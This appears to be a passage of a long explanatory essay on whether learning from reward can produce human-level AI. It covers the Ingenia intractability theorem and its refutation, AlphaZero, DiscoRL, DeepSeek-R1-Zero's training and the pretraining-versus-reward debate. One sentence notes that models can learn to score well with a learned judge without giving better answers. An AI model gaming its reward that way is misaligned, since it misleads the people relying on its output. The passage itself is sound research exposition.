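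If a system did all this, it would be far stronger evidence for the 2021 conjecture than success at any game. It would also answer the objection about culture, provided its designers had not built the answers into its environment. Sequoia Capital says the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and the builders of that world could put a lot of human knowledge into it. If Sutton and Javed are right that no simulator comes close to the complexity of the real world, the agent would also have to keep learning after leaving the simulation.

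## The Ingenia theorem on learning human-like behaviour from data

Investors in Ineffable Intelligence are betting that a machine can learn its way to human-level intelligence and beyond. The replication argument gives them little support, because a program with human-level intelligence could exist even if no learner could find it in a realistic amount of time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) take this position in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, so they do not dispute the argument's second premise. They object to treating what is possible in principle as feasible in practice, or even inevitable. They claim to have proved that training a machine on human data until it behaves like a person is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows astronomically as the situations it must handle become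 more complex. They conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy".

### The AI-by-Learning problem

The theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors and come from the true distribution of human behaviour, $\mathcal{D}$. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The resulting program $A$ must fit into $K$ bits of memory and, for a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, satisfy

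$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

In this formula, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation $s$. If there are 16 possible behaviours and people might display any of four, a program that chose at random would be right 25% of the time. Ingenia's program has to be right more often than that, by a margin of $\epsilon(n)$. The margin may shrink as the situation's length in bits, $n$, grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With $d = 1$ and situations of 1,000 bits, being right 25.1% of the time would be enough. The method may also fail in most attempts, as long as its chance of success, $\delta(n)$, also shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$.

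Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make the task this easy. They reason that if even Ingenia cannot do it, real engineers with messy data and higher standards cannot either.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

Here, an algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. For an input of $n = 100$ bits, $n^3$ steps is a million, while $2^n$ steps is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A problem is tractable if a fast algorithm solves it.

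The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which other work had shown to be hard. The solver can draw examples $(x, y)$ from some distribution, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. The solver also gets a number $k$ and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always computes $y$ correctly from $x$.
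2. No program of at most $k$ bits, however slow, is right with a probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-\delta}}$, where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to find out which case holds. In the second case, a short program can do practically no better than a coin toss. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 1/2$, its advantage is at most $2^{-100}$.

Someone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could proceed as follows:

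1. Run the method on the examples, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program does noticeably better than a coin, and "chance" if it does not.

Suppose that, in the perfect case, each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of producing a program that is right 55% of the time. The probability that fifty attempts all fail is then $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Ten thousand new examples are enough to tell 55% accuracy from 50%, because luck rarely moves the result by more than about one percentage point. In the chance case, there is no such program to find.

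In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes. Both this proof and the procedure above involve random choices, so the theorem assumes that even algorithms that make random choices cannot solve every NP problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

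### Guerzhoy's refutation

The learning method in this procedure receives no data on human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this as the flaw in the proof. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the critique in 2026.

According to Guerzhoy, $\mathcal{D}$ means the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description of AI-by-Learning, but in the proof it means any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A fast method might therefore learn human behaviour and fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction. If the method must instead work on every such distribution, the proof holds, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every efficient rule. Leslie Valiant had already pointed this out in 1984, assuming that certain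 codes are secure.

The proof does not require $\mathcal{D}$ to have anything to do with people. Guerzhoy observes that the same proof, with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in place of human behaviour, would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a trivial task.

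The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. The satisfiability problem, for example, is to decide whether conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all hold at once. It is NP-hard in general, but a fast algorithm solves it when no condition has more than two parts. To prove that human behaviour is intractable to learn, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that it is one of the hard cases. That would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

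The way Hirahara builds the hard cases makes it even less likely that human behaviour is among them. They are based on rules that add up certain digits of $x$ and output whether the total is odd or even. As Hirahara notes, finding a rule that fits the examples is easy, and the hard part is deciding whether a short program can express it. But any such rule can be written in about $n$ bits by marking which of the $n$ digits to add, so the hard cases must be ones in which the program has to be shorter than a single situation, which is $n$ bits long. Large language models, by contrast, take up far more memory than the texts they respond to. Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid the problem by relying on cryptography, as Valiant did, because his result does not need such a tight limit on length. They would still have to connect the rules that are hard to learn with something people do.

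The low standard for success also means that AI-by-Learning, as defined, is probably easy for actual human behaviour. Suppose the situations are questions and the behaviours are strings of 20 letters and spaces. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so a random one is practically never a reply that a person might give. A program that always answers "I don't know" is right whenever a person might say that, perhaps for one question in ten. It beats chance by ten percentage points without learning anything. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail to meet even this standard, which is very hard to believe.

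### Could a better proof work?

Guerzhoy considers whether one could repair the proof by focusing on the most difficult parts of human behaviour. People can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key as long as the message. No learner could predict the result without the key, but neither could another person, so this inability does not rule out human-level intelligence. People also need pen and paper for most long procedures, and a learner given their written working might learn the procedures much more easily.

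A better proof would also have to address inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others. Averaged over all possible rules, no learner beats any other. However, convolutional neural networks do very well on photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Some learner may have a suitable bias for human behaviour, although Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody may ever find it. The refutation leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

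The closest thing to an answer from the theorem's side is van Rooij's view, reported by Guerzhoy, that it is important that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. Such a restriction can make learning much easier. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task that takes exponentially many examples to learn if they may come from any distribution, but only polynomially many if a computer can generate them efficiently. The task is to learn labels that are 0 outside a certain huge set of strings and follow no pattern inside it. An efficient generator can produce only a limited number of the set's members often, so the learner can memorise their labels and guess 0 for all other strings.

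But a generator of random letters can also be sampled efficiently, so this condition does not single out human behaviour. Blanc and colleagues also show that making the generator slightly more complex can make a task exponentially harder, so a proof about human behaviour would need to describe quite precisely what generates that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues have kept to their conclusion, and van Rooij repeats the result in a preprint for psychologists. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026) announced a paper in which van Rooij and Guest warn against substituting AI models for human thinking in research. Their warning may be good advice, but it does not depend on the theorem.

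### Examples and computing time

A learner needs examples, and computing time to use them. The number of examples it needs is called its sample complexity. The two requirements can differ greatly, as with rules that label a string of 40 digits by whether the total of certain digits is odd or even. There are $2^{40}$ such rules, or about 1.1 trillion. Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so a little over 40 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. Checking the rules one by one could take 1.1 trillion tests, but an algebraic method called Gaussian elimination finds the right one in roughly $40^3 = 64{,}000$ steps.

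If some of the labels are wrong, moderately more examples still determine the rule. But Gaussian elimination no longer works, and no known method stays fast as the number of digits grows.

Sometimes a learner can make up for a lack of time with more data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) proves that, if NP problems take exponential time, there are tasks that a slow learner could master from a few examples but for which every fast learner needs about $n^3$, which is a billion when $n = 1{,}000$. The same holds for any other power of $n$. A machine that needs far more examples than a child may therefore have enough information early on and lack only a fast way to use it.

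### Reward for imitation and reward for results

An agent rewarded for matching human behaviour has the same problem as Dr. Ingenia. Anyone with recorded examples can give an agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what the person did. A reinforcement learning algorithm that learned quickly from this reward would be a fast method for AI-by-Learning, so a valid theorem about human behaviour would rule it out too. The agent would also have less information than Ingenia, who sees what the person did, because it finds out only whether its guess was right.

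An agent rewarded for winning at Go or curing patients does not have to behave as a person would. In AI-by-Learning, by contrast, even a brilliant move counts as an error if no person would make it. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" cognition as if the two went together, but even if their proof were sound, it would not apply to an agent that became as capable as people by learning from results, which is what Silver and Sutton hope for.

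### A combination lock

Learning from results can be intractable for other reasons. Suppose a lock opens after 40 correct choices between left and right, and an agent gets a reward of 1 if it opens and 0 otherwise. Each failure eliminates only one of the $2^{40}$ possible sequences, again about 1.1 trillion. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take about 35,000 years. A computer that made a million attempts per second would finish in less than 13 days, but with 80 choices it would need 38 billion years. If all sequences are equally likely, no learning algorithm can do better on average than trying them one by one in any order, because the reward contains no other information.

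Even a little extra information changes this completely:

| What the agent has to go on | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Only whether the lock opened | 1.1 trillion |
| The second half of the sequence repeats the first | 1,048,576 |
| A click after every ten correct choices | 4,096 |
| A list of 1,000 sequences that includes the right one | 1,000 |
| The number of correct choices in each attempt | 41 |
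| A demonstration | 1 |

A designer could supply the clicks or the count as extra rewards. The repetition helps only an agent that knows about it or tends to try repetitive sequences first, which would be an inductive bias. The list and the demonstration must come from someone who already knows something about the lock, much as people get most of what they know from other people.

Feedback must also be reliable enough to be useful. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical box that displays "warmer" or "colder" whenever someone presses a button during a search. The display is accurate about once in $10^{30}$ presses and random the rest of the time. The box provides some information, but the searcher would need something like $10^{60}$ presses to tell a single hint from noise.

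### Evolution as a search

Whether training by reward can produce human-level intelligence depends partly on whether the search gets feedback on partial progress. Evolution, the only search known to have succeeded, could reach the human genome in steps because each of our ancestors survived and reproduced with the genes it had. If nervous systems had been useless until they were complete, natural selection could not have favoured the intermediate stages.

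Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution to argue against the claim that human-level language is intractable for machines. Arguments for that claim usually assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm. Suppose that a physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language, and that producing such organisms is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy considers it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened.

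A third possibility is that the search took a lot of computation and Earth had the resources for it. "Intractable" describes how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, not whether a single problem of fixed size can be solved. The 40-choice lock belongs to an intractable family, yet a fast computer can open it in under two weeks. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a related point in criticising arguments from complexity theory for leaving out constant factors and additional resources.

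Evolution is also a poor counterexample to the Ingenia theorem. Our ancestors only had to survive, not match a record of human behaviour, and they happened to evolve into humans. Evolution's success is better evidence for learning from results than for learning by imitation.

Guerzhoy mentions a selection effect that makes luck less far-fetched than it sounds. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to ask how likely that was. Suppose intelligence evolves on one planet in $10^{20}$ and the universe has $10^{24}$ planets. It would then evolve about 10,000 times, and everyone who wondered about the odds would live on one of those planets. They would also find themselves on such a planet if the odds were one in two. In a 2012 paper on evolutionary arguments and selection effects, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained that the strength of the evidence depends on whether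 a theory becomes more likely if it implies that more observers exist, which is disputed. If it does, our existence favours the view that intelligence evolves easily.

Evidence from other animals is less open to this objection. Octopuses and crows solve difficult problems, and their intelligence evolved largely independently of ours. People could have existed without clever octopuses, so a selection effect does not easily explain them. These animals suggest that evolving a good part of the way to human intelligence did not take extraordinary luck, but they provide little evidence about the last part, because human-like language seems to have evolved only once.

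A selection effect would not help engineers. If the process had only a one in $10^{20}$ chance of succeeding on Earth, a laboratory that repeated it would almost certainly fail.

Repeating the evolution of nervous systems would take an enormous amount of computation. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of it within one year would require a computer capable of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail of each neuron matters. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons put the total at around $10^{41}$ operations. A hundred thousand chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, would need about 30 trillion years to do that many.

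Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a 2021 essay that machines will use computation very differently from biology, so such figures are of little use for predicting what AI will need. The estimates also count only computation in nervous systems, and simulating bodies and their surroundings in detail could take far more. On the other hand, natural selection has no foresight, and much of it acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to disease. Turing expected an experimenter to be faster than evolution because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. The figures are best read as a rough estimate of the computation needed to copy evolution's method, which engineers have no reason to do.

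### Five kinds of objection

Guerzhoy also sorts doubts about language models into five types. They fit objections to the replication argument equally well.

| Type | What the objector claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program could do what people do | Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Intractable | A program could, but it would take far too long to run | The frame problem, as Jerry Fodor described it |
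| Unlearnable | A fast enough program exists, but no feasible training would produce it | The Ingenia theorem |
| Unrepresentable | This kind of system has no room for such a program | Simple word-prediction models |
| Category error | What people do is not computation at all | Searle's denial that a simulation understands |

The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. Doing this perfectly is intractable in general, but people do it well enough within seconds. So if a computer can simulate a brain with a reasonable amount of computation, a system with human-level performance is tractable to run. AIXItl's exponential running time is a similar problem, but it is a property of one very wasteful algorithm and does not show that others must be slow.

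The fourth type is easiest to prove for simple systems. An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, so it cannot add two arbitrarily long numbers. Such objections are much weaker against large neural networks, which can represent a very wide range of programs.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments that seem to be of another type are really about learnability. Landgrebe and Smith's is one of them, because they concede that a suitable program exists and deny only that anyone can obtain it.

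Claims that a system cannot learn something are also the easiest to overturn by experiment. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that GPT-2, an early language model, could not complete the sentence "Three plus five equals", and argued that no system trained only on text could do so. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums the same year.

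## Systems trained by reward, from AlphaZero to the models of 2026

GPT-3 learned to do sums by predicting text, without any reward. A few systems have instead learned from reward without any human examples. The best known is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The leading language models of 2026 use both kinds of training, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from reward.

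### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, began by imitating games between strong human players. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at a time when, according to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, experts thought that play at that level was at least ten years away. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero managed without the human games. It started by playing at random and improved by playing against itself, repeating four steps:

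1. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, along with a value $v$ that estimates how the game will end.
2. A tree search explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has seldom tried. The program then plays move $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, which is higher the more often the search tried that move.
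3. The game ends with a result $z$ of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. This is the only reward.
4. The network's parameters change to reduce the following quantity, plus a small penalty for large parameters:

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each, but the search chooses the first 90% of the time. The second term is then 0.69, and it falls to 0.33 if the network changes its probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The network learns to predict the search's choices without searching, and the next search starts from better probabilities. The results of finished games keep the value estimates accurate, so the search favours moves that actually lead to wins.

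AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two. The fully trained versions then played 100 games against each opponent:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

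During those four hours, 5,000 specialised chips played games and 64 more trained the network. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself over the whole training run. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many.

AlphaZero also had the rules of the game, which it used to simulate positions during its search and to score finished games. This made it partly a planner in Leike's sense, since the only information it lacked was what its opponent would play, and its opponent was a copy of itself. Self-play also solved the combination lock problem, in which almost every attempt fails and teaches the agent next to nothing. A beginner playing against itself wins about as often as it loses, so it can learn to tell its better moves from its worse ones. It could not do this by playing only against Stockfish,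 because it would lose every game.

DeepMind used the same algorithm and nearly all the same settings for the three games, but trained a separate network for each. The algorithm was therefore fairly general, but each trained agent could play only one game.

In 2022 DeepMind took the approach beyond board games with AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. Its designers turned the problem into a single-player game with a penalty for every multiplication. Without human examples, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices in 47 multiplications, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The best previous method, from 1969, took 49. The approach works where people can write down exact rules and a computer can keep score, and most human work doesn't meet those conditions.

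### A learning rule discovered by a machine

People wrote AlphaZero's learning rule, but Oh et al. (2025) reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered one itself. Their system, DiscoRL, searches for a good way to turn an agent's experience into changes in its policy.

The rule is a neural network called the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Its parameters are random at first, so the rule is useless. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, use it to learn. The system then measures how well they do, calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the results, and adjusts the meta-network to improve them. It repeats this process many times.

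A simple case is the agent that learned to value a tone before a drop of juice. Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ were the only part of the rule left to discover. After twenty trials the tone's value is $1 - (1-\alpha)^{20}$, and the slope of this expression is

$$20(1-\alpha)^{19} \approx 2.7 \quad \text{at } \alpha = 0.1$$

The slope is positive, so a higher learning rate would have helped. Raising it to 0.11 increases the final value from 0.88 to 0.90. DiscoRL adjusts the many parameters of the meta-network in the same way.

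In temporal-difference learning, designers decide that the agent should predict future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions that have no preassigned meaning, and the meta-network determines what they come to represent. Some of these predictions turned out to carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how varied the agent's own future actions would be.

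The team discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. It scored 13.86 on those games, more than any rule designed by people, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human games tester scores 1, and the score is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. So in a typical game, the agents beat random play by about 14 times as much as the tester did. The rule also worked well in environments not used to discover it, such as NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. The team discovered a second, stronger rule, Disco103, using a larger and more varied set of environments.

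*Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* doubted whether human researchers could design good enough agents. DiscoRL suggests that they may not have to design the learning rule by hand, and that more computing power and more varied environments lead to better rules. But people still chose the environments, the form of the agents and the measure of success. Each environment gave a score and let the agent start again after failing. Even with a good learning rule, an agent would still need an environment rich enough to require human-level intelligence, and enough computing power to learn in it.

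Other researchers have used language models to search for learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which writes and tests programs, found new algorithms for games in which players have hidden information. AlphaEvolve's language models were trained on human writing and code, so human knowledge contributed to the search.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

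*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) showed how reward could improve a language model. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. Developers usually then train such a model on worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped this step for a version called R1-Zero because it thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

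In the terms of reinforcement learning, the question and the text written so far are the history, each new token is an action, and the reward comes at the end. The training repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a question in mathematics, programming or logic, and ask it to write out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. Sample 16 responses.
3. Check them by fixed rules. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs submitted code on test cases. A response earns reward for being correct and for having the required format.
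4. Make responses that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

The last step gives the algorithm its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization. If $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises a response's probability and a negative one lowers it. Further terms in the objective keep the model from changing too much at once. If every response has the right format, only correctness matters:

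| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare correct response has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. The method therefore depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds. If the base model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups contain at least one correct response. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 62,500 contains a correct response.

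During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. When the model answered each question 16 times and the most common answer counted, it reached 86.7%.

R1-Zero's responses also became much longer. It began to check its work and try alternative methods, and at one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" far more often while doing so. The training did not reward these habits directly, but the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of people reasoning step by step, so the model did not have to learn to check its work from scratch. Its scores also jumped after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, when the engineers doubled the maximum length of a response.

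R1-Zero did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, its text was hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To produce the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, more training on worked responses, and rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
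| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra training hardly changed the scores in mathematics and factual knowledge, but it greatly improved the model's usefulness in ordinary conversation. Models can learn to score well with a learned judge without giving better answers, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling up pure reinforcement learning as an open challenge for tasks, such as writing, that have no reliable reward.

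### Creating abilities or bringing them out

DeepSeek's researchers gave much of the credit to the base model. They wrote that pretraining had enabled it to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. If reinforcement learning does only this, it makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for this view in 2025 by letting models try each problem many times. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ per attempt has a chance of $1 - (1-p)^k$ of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose there are two problems, and training by reward makes the model much better at the first but unable to solve the second:

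| | Success rate on the first problem | Success rate on the second problem | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Models trained by reward did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had many. By contrast, a model could gain new abilities by imitating a stronger model.

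Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' reasoning on hard questions and found valid solutions. Programming problems are also much harder to solve by guessing.

In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied with a longer experiment. They trained a small model by reward for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile the two results. It used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had already seen. Reward extended a model's abilities when pretraining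 had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard for the model but not out of its reach.

Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 kept improving over many thousands of steps of training by reward. Microsoft had not trained it to imitate a stronger model's answers, so such imitation can't explain the gains. But performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points take 9,000 more steps.

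The dispute is partly about words, because a language model gives some probability, however small, to every possible text. Suppose training maximises expected reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best possible policy then gives response $o$ a probability of

$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

DeepSeek used a penalty of this general kind with $\beta = 0.001$. Under the best policy for that value, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's odds against an unrewarded one by $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. A correct proof with a probability of $10^{-100}$ in the base model would become almost certain. In this sense, the best policy only changes the probabilities of responses the base model could already produce. But training can reinforce only the responses it samples, and in practice it would never sample a proof this improbable.

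Practice on easier problems can make hard ones reachable. Suppose a solution requires a chain of steps, all of which have to be right:

| Success rate per step | Solving a 20-step problem | Solving a 1,000-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 1 in $10^{46}$ |
| 99.9% | 98% | 37% |

A model that gets 90% of steps right can learn from 20-step problems, because most groups of 16 attempts will include a success. If practice raises its reliability to 99.9% and this carries over to longer problems, it can solve ones it would never have solved before. In practice this would be a new ability, though one could say that reward had only made existing skills more reliable.

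### The shares of pretraining and reward

Turing's limit on what a pupil can learn from rewards and punishments gives one way to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining. R1-Zero produced 512 responses in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. Judging each one right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, so the whole run provided at most 0.67 megabytes, about as much as a long novel in plain text, whereas pretraining had supplied 14.8 trillion tokens.

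This comparison understates the importance of reward. The results of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games contained at most about nine megabytes of information, yet it became far better than any human player. In mathematics, as in chess, the rules determine which answers are right, and a learner mainly needs the computation to find them. No amount of computation can supply facts about the world, such as a country's capital or the side effects of a drug, so a system has to get these from observation or from people.

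Developers disclose little about how they divide computing power between pretraining and reward training. DeepSeek put the reward training of R1-Zero at about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining the base model, so reward training used less than 4% of the total. By contrast, xAI announced in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 by reward on the scale of pretraining.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what each kind of training contributes. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compares reasoning models with publicly downloadable parameters that came out at different times but were equally good at prediction after pretraining. On an index of general capability, these models improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points in a year,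 about 5 would have come without better prediction. Reward accounts for only some of those 5 points, because they also include gains from imitating worked examples and from letting models reason for longer. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods are mostly "harnessing" that intelligence. The post also gives OpenAI's measurements of log-perplexity, which is the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about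 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as evidence against some observers' view that pretraining was running out of improvements. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The measurements all use text from OpenAI's own code, so progress on other kinds of text may have been different.

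These figures show that pretraining improved quickly, but not that it produced the new mathematics. Companies normally train a base model by reward before using it, and better prediction may make that training effective. Pretraining and reward training are also becoming harder to separate. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As more such text appears online, a model trained only to predict will also imitate systems that other companies trained by reward.

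### Where things stood in December 2026

In September 2026 a large team of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

AI also improved quickly at longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person takes. Time horizons on their largely software tasks rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026, and were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

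The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. Kinniment and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR also set tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

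The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. Progress had sped up on three measures, which were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. It had not sped up on another test, WeirdML V2, perhaps because training by reward had not focused on that test's set-up. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this comparison.

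This pattern is what one would expect if reward were responsible for much of the recent progress. Better pretraining explains it less easily, although OpenAI measured the improvement in pretraining on code, one of the areas where abilities grew fastest. The pattern also suggests that the lack of a good reward can hold a system back. For example, a researcher may not find out for years whether a new direction was a good choice, and people may disagree even then.

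Like the pupil Turing had in mind, the systems of 2026 do not learn from reward alone. Nobody built these systems by copying a brain, but pretraining imitates human behaviour, so a base model roughly and partially replicates the behaviour of the people who wrote its data. Training by reward then takes the model beyond what those people did.

These systems match or exceed skilled people on many tasks, which is strong evidence that reward is a powerful part of a larger method but much weaker evidence that reward alone would be enough. AlphaZero and AlphaTensor used no human data, but each of their networks learned only one narrow kind of task. The language models can do a much wider range of tasks, but all of them were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

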